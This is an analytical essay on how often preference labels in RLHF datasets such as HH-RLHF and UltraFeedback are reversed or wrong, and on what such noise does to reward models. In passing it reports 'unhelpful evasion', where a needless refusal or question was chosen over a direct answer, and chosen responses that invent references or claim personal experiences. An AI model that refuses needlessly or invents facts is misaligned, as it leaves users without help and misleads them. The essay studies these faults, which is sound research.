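### Fault rates in flagged and random pairs

Gemini blamed the label of the flagged pair in 32.4% of cases. In a random sample of training pairs, it did so in 14.9%. The flags therefore work, but the random sample says more about the dataset. Song and colleagues took several samples:

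| Training pairs | Number judged | Label at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 349 | 12.0% |
| Random, large sample | 1,490 | 14.9% |
| Random, small sample | 350 | 19.7% |
| Flagged | 8,485 | 32.4% |

In the two random samples combined, 15.8% of the pairs had wrong labels, which would be about 25,000 pairs in the whole training set. The audit confirmed 3,873 wrong labels among the flagged pairs and neighbours. That is 2.4% of the training set, so the search probably missed most of the wrong labels.

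Some of the faults are not clear reversals. When Gemini found a contradiction between two pairs but did not pick either one as having the better label, Song and colleagues counted both as faulty. The paper sometimes describes these pairs as having two wrong labels and sometimes as having two bad responses. In the small random sample, 18 of the 69 faults were of this kind. Without them, the fault rate falls from 19.7% to 14.6%. If the same proportion applied to both random samples, the combined rate would fall from 15.8% to about 12%.

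It is hard to tell whether Gemini was too strict or too lenient. Song and colleagues showed it which response the worker had chosen and told it to call a label wrong only if that response was "fundamentally inferior". Both should have reduced the number of labels it called wrong. But they also showed it every pair, even the random ones, next to the neighbour that most contradicted it, as part of a task about finding contradictions, which could have increased the number. Its verdicts were at least fairly stable, since it gave the same answer on 90 of the 99 training pairs it judged twice.

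Gemini also applied the same standard to the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. The errors it found include safety violations, invented facts and web links, responses that break off mid-sentence, and "unhelpful evasion", where the worker chose a needless question or refusal over a direct answer. Choosing an evasive response is probably a mistake in the helpful part, but in the harmless part the worker may have been following the instructions.

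### Three judges and the test set

Song and colleagues flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the test set. Gemini found a contradiction in 38% of the cases, Llama 4 Maverick in 35% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25%. Gemini confirmed 191 errors among these pairs and their neighbours. At least two of the three judges agreed on 118 errors, including some that Gemini had not confirmed, and all three agreed on only 38.

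The 38 unanimous errors are 0.4% of the test set, but neither 38 nor 191 is an estimate of the overall error rate, because the judges read only a small, selected part of the set. Among random test pairs, Gemini marked 18.4% of the labels as wrong. The drop from 191 errors to 118 with a majority of judges and 38 with all three still helps show how far to trust one judge. If the same ratios held for random training pairs, the rate of 15.8% would fall to about 10% with a majority and 3% with all three. They may not hold, since the flagged pairs were already unusual.

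Song and colleagues also had three smaller models choose the better response without seeing the labels. Two were versions of Qwen3.5 and the third was Gemma3-12B.

| Test pairs | Share in which the models preferred the rejected response |
|---|---|
| All | 35–39% |
| Flagged, but cleared by Gemini | 53–61% |
| Confirmed as errors by Gemini | 73–83% |
| Confirmed by all three judges | 87–95% |

The models' choices support the confirmed errors, especially the unanimous ones, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect preferences that language models share. The second row is more surprising, because the other models picked the rejected response more often than not even where Gemini accepted the label. One of them had helped select these pairs, which inflates its figure, but Gemma had not, and it still picked the rejected response 53% of the time. Many of these pairs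 are presumably close calls, in which a judge who knows the label sees no reason to overturn it and a judge who doesn't know it picks the other response.

Across the whole test set, the models disagreed with the labels about twice as often as Gemini judged them wrong in random test pairs. This ratio roughly measures how much more often a model prefers the rejected response than calls the label wrong.

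### Wrong ratings in HelpSteer2

Song and colleagues applied a similar method to HelpSteer2, where people rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Of the 8,433 responses with the top rating, they flagged 344 that made good answers to similar prompts less predictable. For each flagged response, they looked for a similar response to a similar prompt that was rated below 2, which produced 70 comparisons. Gemini found a real contradiction in 18 of these (26%), compared with 4 (6%) in a control group of 70 unflagged comparisons.

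A student wanted articles about road-reporting systems for a final project. The response listed papers attributed to engineering organisations and got a 4, the top rating, although the researchers could not verify any of the papers. A response to a very similar question cited equally doubtful statistics and got a 1. A list of dates for 2024 with every Thursday wrong also got a 4.

These are wrong ratings rather than reversed labels, and they were selected too heavily to give an error rate for HelpSteer2. But they would become reversed labels if someone made pairs from the ratings and matched an answer containing invented references with an honest answer rated 3. They also suggest that the problem is not confined to 2022 crowdworkers, since raters with more detailed scales also rewarded answers that merely looked well researched.

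### How labels come to be reversed

Some labels are reversed because a falsehood sounded right, and others because the workers judged something different from what a later reader cares about. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reproduces a pair in which a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. The paper argues that the rejected response in HH-RLHF is often the safer one because the labels reflect helpfulness.

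This explanation is only partly convincing. Workers judged harm in the harmless part, and a request for a politician's address looks like red teaming. Neither response reveals the address, so a worker looking for the more harmful one had little basis for choosing. Also, by the paper's own counts, an unsafe response was chosen over a safe one in only 1.8% of its HH-RLHF pairs.

Workers may also make choices they don't hold firmly. Wu tested this in March 2026 with 50 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF's test set. After half of the choices, a new page showed only the response the person had selected and asked why it was better. In four cases per person, Wu secretly showed the other response instead.

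Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants didn't report any. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other response, which states that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

It would be wrong to conclude that 91% of preferences are arbitrary. The swap came after the choice, and people had no strong reason to suspect the website. Their explanations were also less confused than the headline figure suggests:

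| Explanation given after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the substituted response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people remembered which response they had liked and justified that one. Only a fifth of the explanations clearly defended a response the participant had just rejected. The experiment is better evidence about checking labels than about making them. Asking workers for a written reason will probably not reveal that they clicked the wrong button.

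Wu also found that the participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, even less often than the Anthropic researchers' choices had. Wu selected fairly short responses, so some of the pairs may have been unusually close. The participants also chose the response they thought was better overall, even in pairs that the original workers had judged only for harm.

Wu puts the error rate in HH-RLHF's labels at 10–15%, based on the 63% agreement between researchers and workers, but doesn't show the calculation. Under the formula above, error rates of 10–15% for both groups would produce 63% agreement if roughly half of all pairs were toss-ups. That share is plausible, but the agreement figure can't confirm it.

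Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people also contradict themselves. They used two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100, PRISM and PluriHarms, because HH-RLHF doesn't record who labelled what. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" answered with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

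Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. Their figures also come from ratings instead of comparisons, so they can't be converted into a share of reversed labels. Most relevant here, the inconsistency was not random, since the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half. If the same were true of HH-RLHF's workers, careless labels would tend to favour harmful responses, and collecting more of them would not cancel out the errors.

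### A defensible range

The estimates fall into two groups according to what counts as a reversal. Percentages are shares of the sample, except in the rows for Yeh and colleagues and for the flagged pairs, where they are shares of the training set.

| Source | Judge | Sample | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, told the label | About 2,000 pairs | Wrong order is the main fault | 0.9% |
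| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | GPT-4o-mini | 49,388 pairs | Chosen response unsafe, rejected one safe | 1.8% |
| Song and colleagues, flagged pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told the label | 8,500 pairs and their neighbours | Label clearly wrong | 2.4% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Eight reward models, then three people | 40 relabelled pairs | All eight models object and people confirm | About 4.6% |
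| Song and colleagues, random pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told the label | 1,837 training pairs | Label clearly wrong | 15.8% |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Ten reward models | Whole training set | Average margin below zero | About 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 76,256 pairs, almost certainly all helpful | Prefers the rejected response | 27.5% |
| Song and colleagues, blind models | Three smaller models | Whole test set | Prefer the rejected response | 35–39% |
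| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic's researchers | About 320 pairs | Disagree with the worker | 37% |
| Wu | 50 people | 1,000 choices | Disagree with the label | 43.9% |

The rates of 25% and above measure how often a second judge would choose differently, so they overestimate mistakes by including the second judge's own errors and pairs in which neither response is clearly better. The rates below 5% are underestimates because each comes from a method that could find only some of the reversed labels.

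A defensible estimate is that the rejected response is clearly better in 10–20% of HH-RLHF, or about 16,000 to 32,000 training pairs. The share based on Gemini's verdicts on random pairs falls within this range, and discounting it for disagreement among the three judges gives about 10%. GPT-4 preferred the rejected response in 27.5% of pairs. If 22% of pairs are true ties, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, GPT-4 would reverse about half of those by chance, or 11% of all pairs. Subtracting these leaves 16.5%, which is also within the range but still includes GPT-4's own mistakes.

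Both calculations rely on language models. People who didn't know the original labels could produce a more reliable estimate by relabelling a large random sample, with a tie option and enough time to check facts. Until someone does that, 15% is a reasonable working figure for reversed labels in HH-RLHF, and the 27.5% and 37% figures are better described as rates of disagreement.

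## Datasets labelled by AI scores, ratings or votes

Crowdworkers compared two responses directly for HH-RLHF. In UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and SHP, each response first gets its own score, and the rejected response is the one in the pair with the lower score. The contents of the rejected side then depend on who wrote the responses, what the score measures and which responses a developer pairs.

### From four scores to one pair

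In one UltraFeedback prompt, a user is planning four or five days in Cairo with a grandfather, grandmother, mother and sister. The user wants to avoid too much walking, but three of the family like adventure sports. A copy of the dataset's description on Hugging Face includes answers from four models. GPT-4's answer includes a carriage and a wheelchair for the grandparents, and sandboarding and quad biking for the others. WizardLM-7B's includes kayaking on the Nile and a flight to Petra in Jordan. StarChat's lists famous sights but no sports. Falcon-40B's includes rafting on the Nile and diving in the Red Sea, which is hours away.

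GPT-4 was also the judge. It gave Falcon's answer 2 out of 5 for instruction following and 3 each for honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, an average of 2.75. One of its reasons, that the answer ignored the family's interest in adventure sports, was wrong, because the answer has a sentence about that interest.

The description doesn't include the other three answers' ratings, so the table below shows each model's average rating across the whole dataset instead. These averages come from a Stanford page about *UltraFeedback*.

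| Answer by | Mean rating | Gap to the best | Best against worst | Best against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.50 (stand-in) | – | Chosen | Chosen |
| WizardLM-7B | 3.45 (stand-in) | 1.05 | Not used | Rejected, one chance in three |
| StarChat | 3.15 (stand-in) | 1.35 | Not used | Rejected, one chance in three |
| Falcon-40B | 2.75 | 1.75 | Rejected | Rejected, one chance in three |

If an auditor accepts any answer rated 3 or higher, pairing the best answer with the worst puts an acceptable answer over an unacceptable one. Pairing the best with a random other answer gives two acceptable answers two times out of three, and the average gap between the paired answers falls from 1.75 to 1.38.

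The random rule is the usual one. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) credits it to the team that trained Zephyr, an open chatbot from 2023. The resulting dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, has 61,100 training pairs, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* still used it in March 2026. Some researchers relabel the pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) kept the two responses in each pair but used a smaller model, PairRM, to choose which one to label as rejected.

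The rule also affects which models write the rejected answers. Three of the dataset's 17 models (Alpaca-7B, Falcon-40B and Pythia-12B) average below 3. If answers always ranked in the order of their models' averages, those three would write 58% of the rejected answers under best against worst, but only 24% under best against random. The four models that average above 4 would write almost none under best against worst and about 8% under best against random. Real answers don't always follow this order, so the actual difference is probably smaller, but the random rule clearly puts more good answers on the rejected side.

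A strong model can also lose because of its instructions. UltraFeedback added a hidden instruction to each request, telling the model to be especially helpful, truthful or honest, or to state how confident it was. The same model might therefore answer one prompt fully and another hesitantly.

For some prompts, no rule for pairing answers can produce a useful contrast. One prompt asks for a translation from Oriya to Tamil, two Indian languages, and GPT-4 gave all four answers the lowest rating on every aspect. Falcon's answer is repetitive, broken Tamil that ends in web-page code. Any pair made from these four would contain two bad answers. Another prompt is a garbled advertisement for an essay-writing service with no clear question, and all four answers got top marks. Because the mean ratings are tied in both cases, whoever builds the pairs has to leave them out or choose the rejected answer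 arbitrarily.

A large gap in scores doesn't always mean a clear difference in quality either. For a request to describe the model's "personal experience" of being on stage, GPT-4 gave a 5 to MPT-30B's answer, which contained an invented account of a racing heart and bright lights. It gave a 3 to WizardLM-7B's answer, which contained a disclaimer that an AI has no such experience and a general description of stage nerves. Someone who wanted creative writing would agree with GPT-4, but someone who cared most about honesty might not.

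### Using all six pairs

The dataset's makers used multiple pairs per prompt to train their reward model, UltraRM. They trained it on 340,025 of the 383,802 possible pairs (six for each of 63,967 prompts). If they dropped pairs only because of equal scores, about 11% of all possible pairs were ties.

When a developer uses all six pairs, the "rejected" label is even weaker evidence that an answer is bad. With the ratings above, StarChat's answer would be rejected twice and chosen once, over Falcon's. But a reward model trained on all six pairs can learn the whole ranking, which it couldn't learn from a single pair.

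*UltraFeedback* also describes a way to keep some information about the size of each gap. The makers subtracted an extra term, $m$, inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two answers' scores, rescaled to be at most 1. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is about 0.69 when $m$ is close to 0 and 1.31 when $m$ is 1. Pairs that GPT-4 scored further apart therefore have more influence on training. For datasets that record only which response won, the makers set $m$ to 0. The ordinary DPO loss has no such term, so it treats a pair rated 5 and 4.75 the same as a pair rated 5 and 1.

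The choice of pairs can greatly affect the finished model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared several rules for choosing pairs from new responses to UltraFeedback's prompts, including UltraFeedback's own rule and MaxMin, which presumably pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The figures are gains over the untrained model, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | UltraFeedback's rule | MaxMin |
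|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.037 | +0.022 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | −0.001 | −0.016 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | +0.039 | +0.150 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, with an AI judge) | +0.072 | +0.289 |
| RewardBench 2 (reward models) | +0.287 | +0.318 |

MaxMin's average gain on the first four tests was three times as large, but nearly all of the advantage came from TruthfulQA and the chat test. MaxMin did slightly worse at mathematics and at following exact instructions. Wider gaps seem to make a model's answers more appealing to an AI judge, but they do not improve results on every test.

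### The UltraFeedback scoring error

Besides the four aspect ratings, GPT-4 gave each UltraFeedback response a written critique and an overall score out of 10, judging one response at a time. The Zephyr team used the overall score to pick the chosen response.

Some of those scores were badly wrong. The data-annotation company Argilla described the problem in *notus-7b-v1*, which it published with a chatbot in late 2023. Its staff sorted the pairs by the chosen response's score and started reading from the highest. They found hundreds of poor responses that had very high scores, usually 10, but highly negative critiques. They reported the error to the dataset's makers and told the Zephyr team. By the time they published, they had narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

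Argilla doesn't say what caused the error, though software storing a 1 as a 10 could explain why a scathing critique came with a score of 10. A terrible response with that score would nearly always become the chosen one, so a better response would be rejected.

Argilla avoided the faulty score by making new pairs from the mean of the four aspect ratings, which changed the chosen response in about 50% of cases. The scoring bug explains only a small part of that change, even if it altered the chosen response in all two thousand affected examples, because they are about 3% of the prompts. Wu later overstated the bug's effect by describing it as the reason corrected ratings "select a different preferred response in nearly half of all examples".

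Most of the change must come from the switch to a different kind of score. With four responses, two unrelated scores would give different winners 75% of the time, so 50% is a lot of disagreement between two sets of scores from the same judge. The most likely reason is that many prompts have two or more good responses that are nearly tied. GPT-4 may also have been less consistent when it saw one response at a time, as the dataset's makers suspected.

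The switch gives a rough idea of how many labels depend on the scoring method. If the original rejected response was picked at random from the other three, it should have become the new chosen response in a third of the cases that changed, or about 17% of all pairs. In those pairs, GPT-4's mean rating for the original rejected response was at least as high as for the original chosen one.

Argilla trained its chatbot, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data, and the two models scored about the same. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat test with an AI judge, and Zephyr won 90.6%. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, Notus got 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. On a set of academic tests, Notus averaged 52.9 and Zephyr 52.2. Half of the chosen responses had changed, so the similar scores fit the view that most of the changes replaced one good response with another.

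The error may also have affected UltraFeedback's own experiments. *UltraFeedback* compares a version of UltraRM trained on the overall scores with one trained on the mean ratings. The two did about equally well on three test sets, but on comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project, the version trained on overall scores agreed with people 62.0% of the time, against 65.2% for the other. *UltraFeedback* suggests two reasons for the gap. Separate ratings for each aspect may assess a response more precisely than one overall number, and seeing all four responses together may have kept GPT-4's standards consistent. Wrong overall scores could also explain the gap, unless they had already been corrected.

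Argilla's version of the pairs, ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences, avoids this error because it ignores the overall score. When Argilla announced Notus, it was still working on a repair of the original dataset and left open whether corrected overall scores would work better than mean ratings. If a paper describes its pairs only as "highest overall score against a random other response", readers can't tell whether the labels come from the original or the repaired scores.

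### An independent reward model's verdict

People found the error by reading the critiques. In November 2025, Djuhera and colleagues looked for wrong labels on a larger scale by using the reward model FsfairX to score both responses in every pair of their five datasets. In TuluDPO, the ORPO mixture, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. That leaves between 55,000 and 82,000 pairs in TuluDPO alone where the chosen response did not score higher.

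FsfairX's scores matched the labels more often in Code-Preference-Pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that a syntax error or a missing feature makes the worse program easier to recognise. They attribute some of the mismatch in other datasets to arbitrary choices between nearly identical responses.

To avoid relying on one model, they briefly compared it with a second reward model and report similar conclusions. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) separately checked UltraFeedback by rescoring 500 random pairs with two general-purpose reward models, which agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. The first, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, was not trained on UltraFeedback, so its result is better evidence than the one from FsfairX, which was.

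Three reward models can give similar agreement rates for a dataset and still be wrong about individual pairs. UltraRM, which its makers considered the best open reward model of its day, matched people's choices only 71.0% of the time on average across four datasets with human labels. An agreement rate of 70–80% is therefore roughly what a decent reward model achieves on ordinary preference data, and doesn't show that these datasets are unusually bad.

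The disagreement formula used earlier for HH-RLHF gives rough estimates here. If no pairs are toss-ups, and the labels and the reward model are wrong equally often and independently of each other, disagreement on 20–30% of pairs would mean that 11–18% of the labels are wrong. If neither is ever wrong, the same disagreement would mean that 40–60% of pairs are toss-ups. The truth is probably a mixture, but the agreement rate alone can't show which source of disagreement is more common. Djuhera and colleagues nevertheless used the disagreements as a filter when building their own dataset.

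The size of the margin is more informative than its sign. Margins cluster around zero in HelpSteer2 but spread much further in the positive direction in TuluDPO, the ORPO mixture and UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that most HelpSteer2 pairs contain responses of similar quality. Nvidia's annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* judged the pairs similarly, expressing at most a slight overall preference in 55% of them.

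Part of the problem is that Djuhera and colleagues made the pairs from mean scores, which reward complexity and verbosity. The following ratings, on HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4, are invented to show what can happen:

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Long, with a mistake | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |

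The short answer would be rejected even though the annotators had rated it more helpful and more correct. FsfairX could well score it higher than the chosen answer, and the error would then come from the formula, not the annotators.

HelpSteer2 also has weaker prompts. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, rated 35% of them as average, poor or very poor, often because they lacked context or didn't make clear what the user wanted. In each of the other four datasets, it rated more than 75% of prompts good or excellent. Chosen responses to better prompts generally got higher rewards from FsfairX. Djuhera and colleagues see this correlation as evidence that badly written prompts can weaken preference training, but it may instead arise because a vague question gives a reward model less to judge.

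### Helpful answers and harmful words

A label can also look wrong because the second judge applies different criteria. Harmlessness is not one of the four aspects that GPT-4 rated in UltraFeedback, and *UltraFeedback* acknowledges that conversations about safety were not deliberately added. To test how this affects the labels, *Helpful or Safe?* added a third scorer, the safety component of the reward model ArmoRM. It agreed with the labels on only 45.2% of the 500 pairs, slightly but significantly below the 50% expected by chance.

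*Helpful or Safe?* concludes that the labels reflect one trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The result shows that two reasonable criteria can give different labels to the same pair. But 45.2% is close to the 50% expected by chance, and there is little difference in safety to score when, for example, both answers explain how to convert a number to binary. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a conflict between helpfulness and safety decided many of the labels.

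A simpler comparison comes from Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*. They counted words from lists of harmful, offensive and vulgar terms in samples of several datasets. In HH-RLHF, all three kinds were more common in rejected responses. In UltraFeedback, harmful words were more common in chosen ones:

| Words counted | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | UltraFeedback Binarized, chosen | UltraFeedback Binarized, rejected | Argilla's version, chosen | Argilla's version, rejected |
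|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 616 | 779 | 235 | 200 | 317 | 238 |
| Vulgar | 285 | 402 | 82 | 75 | 101 | 70 |
| Offensive | 139 | 221 | 20 | 23 | 41 | 38 |

The counts of harmful words in UltraFeedback are small. In the Binarized sample of 4,828 chosen and 4,828 rejected responses, the difference between 235 and 200 could easily be chance. The difference in Argilla's version, 317 against 238, is less likely to be chance, though several of the words may come from the same response. Hauptvogel and colleagues doubted that the pattern would hold in new data and did not use it when they wrote rules to predict UltraFeedback's labels.

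Length could explain much of the difference in harmful words. Chosen responses were longer on average in every dataset they studied, and a longer response is more likely to contain any given word. If chosen responses in UltraFeedback Binarized were about 18% longer than rejected ones, harmful words would make up the same share of the text on both sides. In Argilla's version, chosen responses would have to be about a third longer. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, chosen responses contained fewer harmful words despite being longer.

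A word count also can't distinguish an answer about the history of poison from instructions for using it. Even in HH-RLHF, where workers judged harm in part of the data, choosing the response with fewer harmful words could decide only 4.4% of pairs, and was right about 58% of the time. The counts suggest that UltraFeedback's labels do little to separate harmful from harmless language, but they don't show that its chosen responses are more dangerous.

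### What Reddit votes measure

SHP ranks comments by their Reddit scores, without a judge or a list of qualities. A comment's score depends on how many people saw it as well as on what they thought of it. SHP requires the chosen comment to be the later one, which removes the advantage of age, but Reddit usually shows popular comments near the top of a discussion, where they collect still more votes. A thorough answer that few people scroll down to can therefore lose to a weaker one that got many votes in its first hour.

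The rejected comment may also be popular. If one comment has 1,100 votes and another has 1,000, readers evidently liked both. To remove such pairs, UltraFeedback kept only those in which the chosen comment had more than twice as many votes as the rejected one, as SHP's creators advised. It also took at most five pairs from each post so that a few busy discussions wouldn't dominate. This left 198,556 pairs, about half of SHP.

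However, a ratio is a poor measure of certainty. A pair of comments with four votes against one passes the filter, but five voters choosing at random between two equally good comments would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. The comments with 1,100 and 1,000 votes fail the filter, although a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the votes were independent.

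Popularity still has something to do with quality. A version of UltraRM that learned only from GPT-4's ratings of UltraFeedback picked the more popular SHP comment 68.4% of the time, without having seen any Reddit votes in preference training. The makers then added pairs from SHP, the helpful part of HH-RLHF and a set of summaries from OpenAI:

| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback only | Trained on all four datasets |
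|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| WebGPT (not used in training) | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Accuracy rose by four to seven points on the three added datasets and hardly changed on WebGPT. The reward model seems to have learned what each group of judges liked. If Reddit votes, crowdworkers' choices and ratings of summaries all measured the same general quality, the extra data should have helped on WebGPT too. The votes in SHP probably reflect the tastes of particular Reddit communities, so many rejected comments may be good answers that didn't suit their audience.

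## What reward models learn from these pairs

Reward models train on clear pairs, close calls, pairs of bad responses and reversed labels, all in the same format. The harm from faulty pairs depends mainly on whether the faults have a pattern. Random mistakes shrink the differences between scores but mostly leave the ranking of responses intact. If many workers share a taste, such as a liking for long answers, the model learns to reward it.

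### Two bad responses still produce a winner

Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the margin, $m$, a pair scored −5 and −7 has the same loss, 0.127, as one scored 5 and 3. It also has the same effect on training, as the slope of the loss shows:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_c} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_r} = 1-\sigma(m)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Training pushes $r_c$ up and $r_r$ down with equal force, which is 0.88 when the margin $r_c - r_r$ is −2, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.12 when it is 2. If the two scores in each pair start out equal, the chosen response in the HH-RLHF pair about framing a homeless man for murder gets the same push as a good recipe chosen over a bad one. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses will get a bad one if all 16 are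 bad, and it may still have a high score.

A reward model can still learn that helping with a murder is bad from pairs about other prompts. It uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores elsewhere. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* warns that training directly on pairs like the one in which "Sure, what's your question?" beat a polite refusal would teach a model to prefer compliance. But by the paper's counts, safe responses beat unsafe ones much more often than they lost to them, so the model should still learn to prefer safe responses overall.

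Revel and colleagues found that a reward model learned to penalise harm from HH-RLHF, even though many of the dataset's comparisons favour a harmful response. They compared versions of OpenAssistant's reward model from before and after it trained on HH-RLHF. With the same prompt and other traits equal, harmless responses scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before this training and 2.09 points higher after it. The later difference is substantial, since that version's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2.

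### What random reversals do to the margin

Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A to response B, and that a fault in the labelling reverses a quarter of all labels at random. A will then be the chosen response in $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 70\%$ of labels. If $p$ is the true preference and $\varepsilon$ the share of labels reversed, the apparent preference is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

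With unlimited data, the margin that minimises the loss is $\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$. In the example, it falls from $\log 9 = 2.20$ to $\log\frac{7}{3} = 0.85$. A still scores higher than B, as it would at any reversal rate below 50%, because $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$.

| True preference | Ideal margin, no reversals | 10% reversed | 25% reversed | 50% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
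| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.07 | 0 |

Reversed labels shrink the reward margin most for clear preferences. The margins for a 99% preference and a 90% preference differ by 2.40 when no labels are reversed, but by only 0.22 when a quarter are. A reward model trained on such labels can still rank the worse response lower, but its scores barely separate a slightly worse response from a much worse one.

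If 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF are reversed at random, the margin for a 90% preference drops from 2.20 to 1.27. If the reversals are not random, the rate could be 15% overall but 60% among some kinds of pair, such as those in which one response contains an invented web link that looks useful. In those pairs, a true preference of 90% would appear as 42%, and the model would learn to reward the wrong response.

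### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, whose March 2026 paper also tested whether people notice swapped choices, measured the effect of random label reversals by training reward models on all of HH-RLHF. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. One set of models used DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and the other used Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. Wu ran each DeBERTa setup with five random seeds and each Gemma setup with three.

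The average margin on the test set halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, changed much less. These are the results for DeBERTa:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
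| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | Not given | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0.15 |

DeBERTa's halving point is close to what the formula predicts. For a pair with a true preference of 90%, the ideal margin halves when 18.75% of labels are reversed. This figure falls for clearer pairs and rises towards 25% for closer ones. It can't exceed 25%, so Gemma kept more of its margin than an ideally trained model would. Gemma was trained for only one pass through the data, which may have left its margins far from the ideal. Wu also estimated the halving point by fitting a curve to only five reversal rates.

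Accuracy holds up because the two scores stay in the same order. With unlimited data, accuracy would not fall at all, but a real model has to learn the order from a limited number of pairs, and reversals make that harder. Wu describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which is fair at a reversal rate of 10%, but at 30% DeBERTa had lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many individual rankings change. DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels reversed ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean model, but its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen even without reversed labels, since models trained on identical labels with different seeds also rank some close pairs differently.

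Statistical tests can detect the damage, but only by comparison with a model trained on clean labels. Comparing five clean models with five corrupted ones revealed even the 10% reversals, and comparing one clean model with one corrupted model revealed them 64% of the time. Nobody has a clean version of HH-RLHF, so developers can't run these tests on models trained on it.

The reversals did not make the models confidently wrong. DeBERTa ranked 39.0% of test pairs correctly with high confidence when the labels were clean and almost none when half were reversed, but its confident mistakes did not increase. This is reassuring about random errors, but annotators tend to make the same mistakes as one another, which Wu's uniform reversals could not reproduce.

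### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Developers use reward models to choose between new responses, so Wu also tested the models on this. Gemma-3n-E4B, another small Google model, wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu took the response each reward model scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, then scored it with the clean reward model.

The clean model scored the response it chose 0.335 higher than a random pick. This gain shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and was about zero at 50%. But every reward model, even the one trained on half-reversed labels, gave its chosen response a higher score when it had more responses to choose from.

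Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. The rise is inevitable, since the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 32. The result is still a useful warning against relying on a reward model's own scores to tell whether its choices are improving. Another weakness is that the judge was the clean reward model, which was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, including the mistakes, and graded its own selections. The experiment shows how far the corrupted models depart from the clean one, but people might have judged the selected responses differently.

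### Close pairs and clear pairs

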